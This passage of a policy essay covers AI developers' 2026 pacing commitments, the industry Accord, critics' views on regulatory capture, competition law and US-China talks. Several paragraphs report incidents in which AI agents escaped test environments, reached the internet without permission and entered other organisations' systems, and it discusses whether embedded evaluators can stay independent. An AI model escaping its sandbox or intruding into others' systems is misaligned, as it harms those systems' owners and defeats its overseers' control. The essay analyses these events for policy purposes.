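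The delay seems to have little effect on the wider race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how soon AI might become dangerous, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. A low figure makes sense if research continues in the meantime and other companies are close behind. At 3 days each, it would take about 120 such delays to gain even one of the extra years that Amodei hopes for. A six-week delay by all the leading developers together should achieve much more, because no rival would be left to move ahead.

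The delay can be a good signal despite its small effect on the race, because a company could give up a lot of money while barely changing when the world gets dangerous AI. But it would be wrong to count the delay as six weeks of extra safety for everybody.

The 14-day wait is smaller still. If Anthropic trained four qualifying models in a year, the waits would total 56 days, about 15% of the year, and its researchers could keep using the previous model on each of those days. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could check the wait to the day, which is one advantage it has over the training delay.

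OpenAI responded within hours, as it had in September. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits would be remarkable if adopted, but nobody has yet agreed how to measure them, so the proposal commits OpenAI to very little. The September exchange had produced a matching promise about evaluators, while this one produced only proposals.

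### The declarations and the breach

In 2026, employees spoke, a chief executive followed, a rival matched him and the government gathered everyone to sign. Each step may have led to the next, but the breach could also have produced much of the same sequence without any of the earlier statements. One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at the reasons people gave for each step.

| Step | Stated reason | Link to an earlier declaration |
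| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' statement, 28 July | AI companies may be close to automating AI research | Repeats Anthropic's June point about missing tools |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Faster progress, and the breach | Uses the employees' phrase and links to their statement |
| Altman's promise, 12 September | Agreement with Amodei | Direct reply |
| OpenAI's training delay, September | A model reached the internet without permission | None apparent |
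| Accord, 29 September | Building public trust | Outside evaluators, as in Amodei's essay and, more loosely, the 2023 White House commitments |
| Anthropic's delay, 30 November | Security and alignment, with no incident | Amodei's September essay |

The employees' statement is about research that AI increasingly does by itself. It builds on arguments from before July and doesn't mention the breach. Organisers would also have needed time to gather more than a thousand signatures, so they may well have begun before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach probably brought the statement more readers and perhaps more signatures, but it doesn't seem to have inspired it.

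The causes of Amodei's change of mind are harder to separate. His January essay already contained a modest version of the second and third steps, with an agreement among democracies and pressure on their rivals. By September he had added urgency and an action that Anthropic would take alone, both of which the essay lacked. He credits the breach and the acceleration about equally, but both became visible in the same few months, so even he may not know which mattered more.

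Altman needed to promise something because OpenAI's agents had escaped in the breach, but the content of his promise came from the essay. He said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the company was already looking for a response. But "we will do the same" answered a specific offer. If Amodei had proposed publishing more test results instead, OpenAI would quite possibly have promised that.

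The incidents shaped the Accord more than the declarations did. Its term on models that hack followed disclosures by three signatories. Mascellino mentions four cases at Anthropic alone in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. The employees' central request was for tools to control the pace of development, but the Accord has no matching term. Officials can tell companies to prevent a particular failure that an incident has revealed, but a warning about the speed of research gives them nothing as definite to require.

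Anthropic's delay is therefore the step that owes most to earlier statements, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. He had said publicly in September that everyone must slow down, so it would have become increasingly awkward for him to keep training at full speed. The declaration may have influenced Anthropic more than its rivals, much as defenders in the laboratory experiments became more willing to fight after issuing threats.

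### Capture, publicity, China and competition law

Critics replied to the September essay within days, and several accused Anthropic of trying to write rules to suit itself. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) argues that audits, reporting deadlines and licensing favour companies with many lawyers. He writes that the expense of a $100 million training run is negligible for Anthropic but could kill a startup. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere, but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and would change as soon as they hindered the company.

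Part of the essay supports the critics. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. If everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. But a company that mainly wanted protection would ask for a federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits, and in November Amodei asked for nearly the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that states should mostly be free to go further than Congress, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it has complied with every rule. A speed limit only at the frontier would also not apply to small companies, though this would depend heavily on where legislators set the threshold.

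Karpf's more damaging criticism is about enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks that evaluators without that backing would come to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic offers entry-level staff around $400,000 and an evaluator earns a fifth of that for similar work, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

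METR's November reports partly answer the concern about capture, since a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have announced that its host might have missed a warning threshold or that most of its best evidence had been removed. But these are the first reports under the new arrangement, when both sides have the most reason to look independent. In October Anthropic set a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Gyges will still be correct unless that leads to a legal right of access.

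Others see the whole campaign as publicity. Trent notes that the essay came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher there who said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thinks that fear attracts investors, recruits and legislators, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

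A statement can be good publicity and still be true, so it is more useful to ask what the company gave up. In September it gave up some privacy and agreed to pay a share of the evaluators' costs. By the end of November it had also given up several weeks of training in the run-up to a share sale, when investors might have preferred to hear about the next model. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay was less expensive than it sounds, because OpenAI was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars privately at the same time.

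Amodei himself raised the objection about China in January, when he said that authoritarian states won't slow down if the democracies do. Trent finds it contradictory to call for a slower frontier while cutting off China's chips to keep it from catching up. The two policies are compatible if the United States is willing to use part of its lead to slow down. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and export controls keep the gap from closing by itself. They could spend three months on safety work and still be six months ahead. If the gap is only three months, the same delay would eliminate it.

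Amodei wants China to agree to limits while the United States tries to hold China back. These aims are in tension, because a government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind has little reason to accept a slower pace. Amodei replies, and Mowshowitz agrees, that there are ways to restrain China other than racing and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This supports slowing down a little without China's agreement, but it does not show how to get that agreement.

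Competition law is the most practical obstacle to an agreement to slow down. Trent calls an agreement between rivals on how fast to improve their products a cartel. Even publicly inviting a rival to make one can be legally risky. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a conference call with analysts to invite its main competitor to end a price war.

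Developers can avoid this problem by taking steps that stop short of an agreement on speed. Any of them can slow down alone, as Anthropic did. Agreements on safety standards usually carry less legal risk than agreements on output, which may be one reason the Accord includes safety standards but no limits on output. American law also generally protects competitors who ask the government for legislation together, as the employees did in July. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and the collapse of the bankers' climate alliance suggests he is right to worry. An explicit exemption from Congress would be the most secure solution, but it would also give Trent his best argument, because the companies would then have the government's permission to limit competition with one another.

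### Talks with Congress and with China

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, the House of Representatives' science committee held a briefing with people from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face, which again focused on loss-of-control incidents. In November, Amodei gave Congress more of a plan. He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, limit the speed at which AI can improve itself, and provide for pacing frontier development as a whole. The first three measures would extend Anthropic's existing practices, but the last two would require a regulator to measure progress and order companies to slow down, which nobody has yet tried.

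Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as power shifts in Washington. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any bill would still need either the signature of a president who wants the companies to police themselves or enough votes to override his veto. Amodei also supports three bills on chips and export controls. These may pass more easily, because a legislator can vote for them without believing that American companies should slow down.

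The United States and China have so far got no further than steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took these steps during a Chinese state visit in September, and also encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could usefully stop one side from mistaking an escaped swarm of agents for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't require either country to train its models more slowly or let either check whether the other had.
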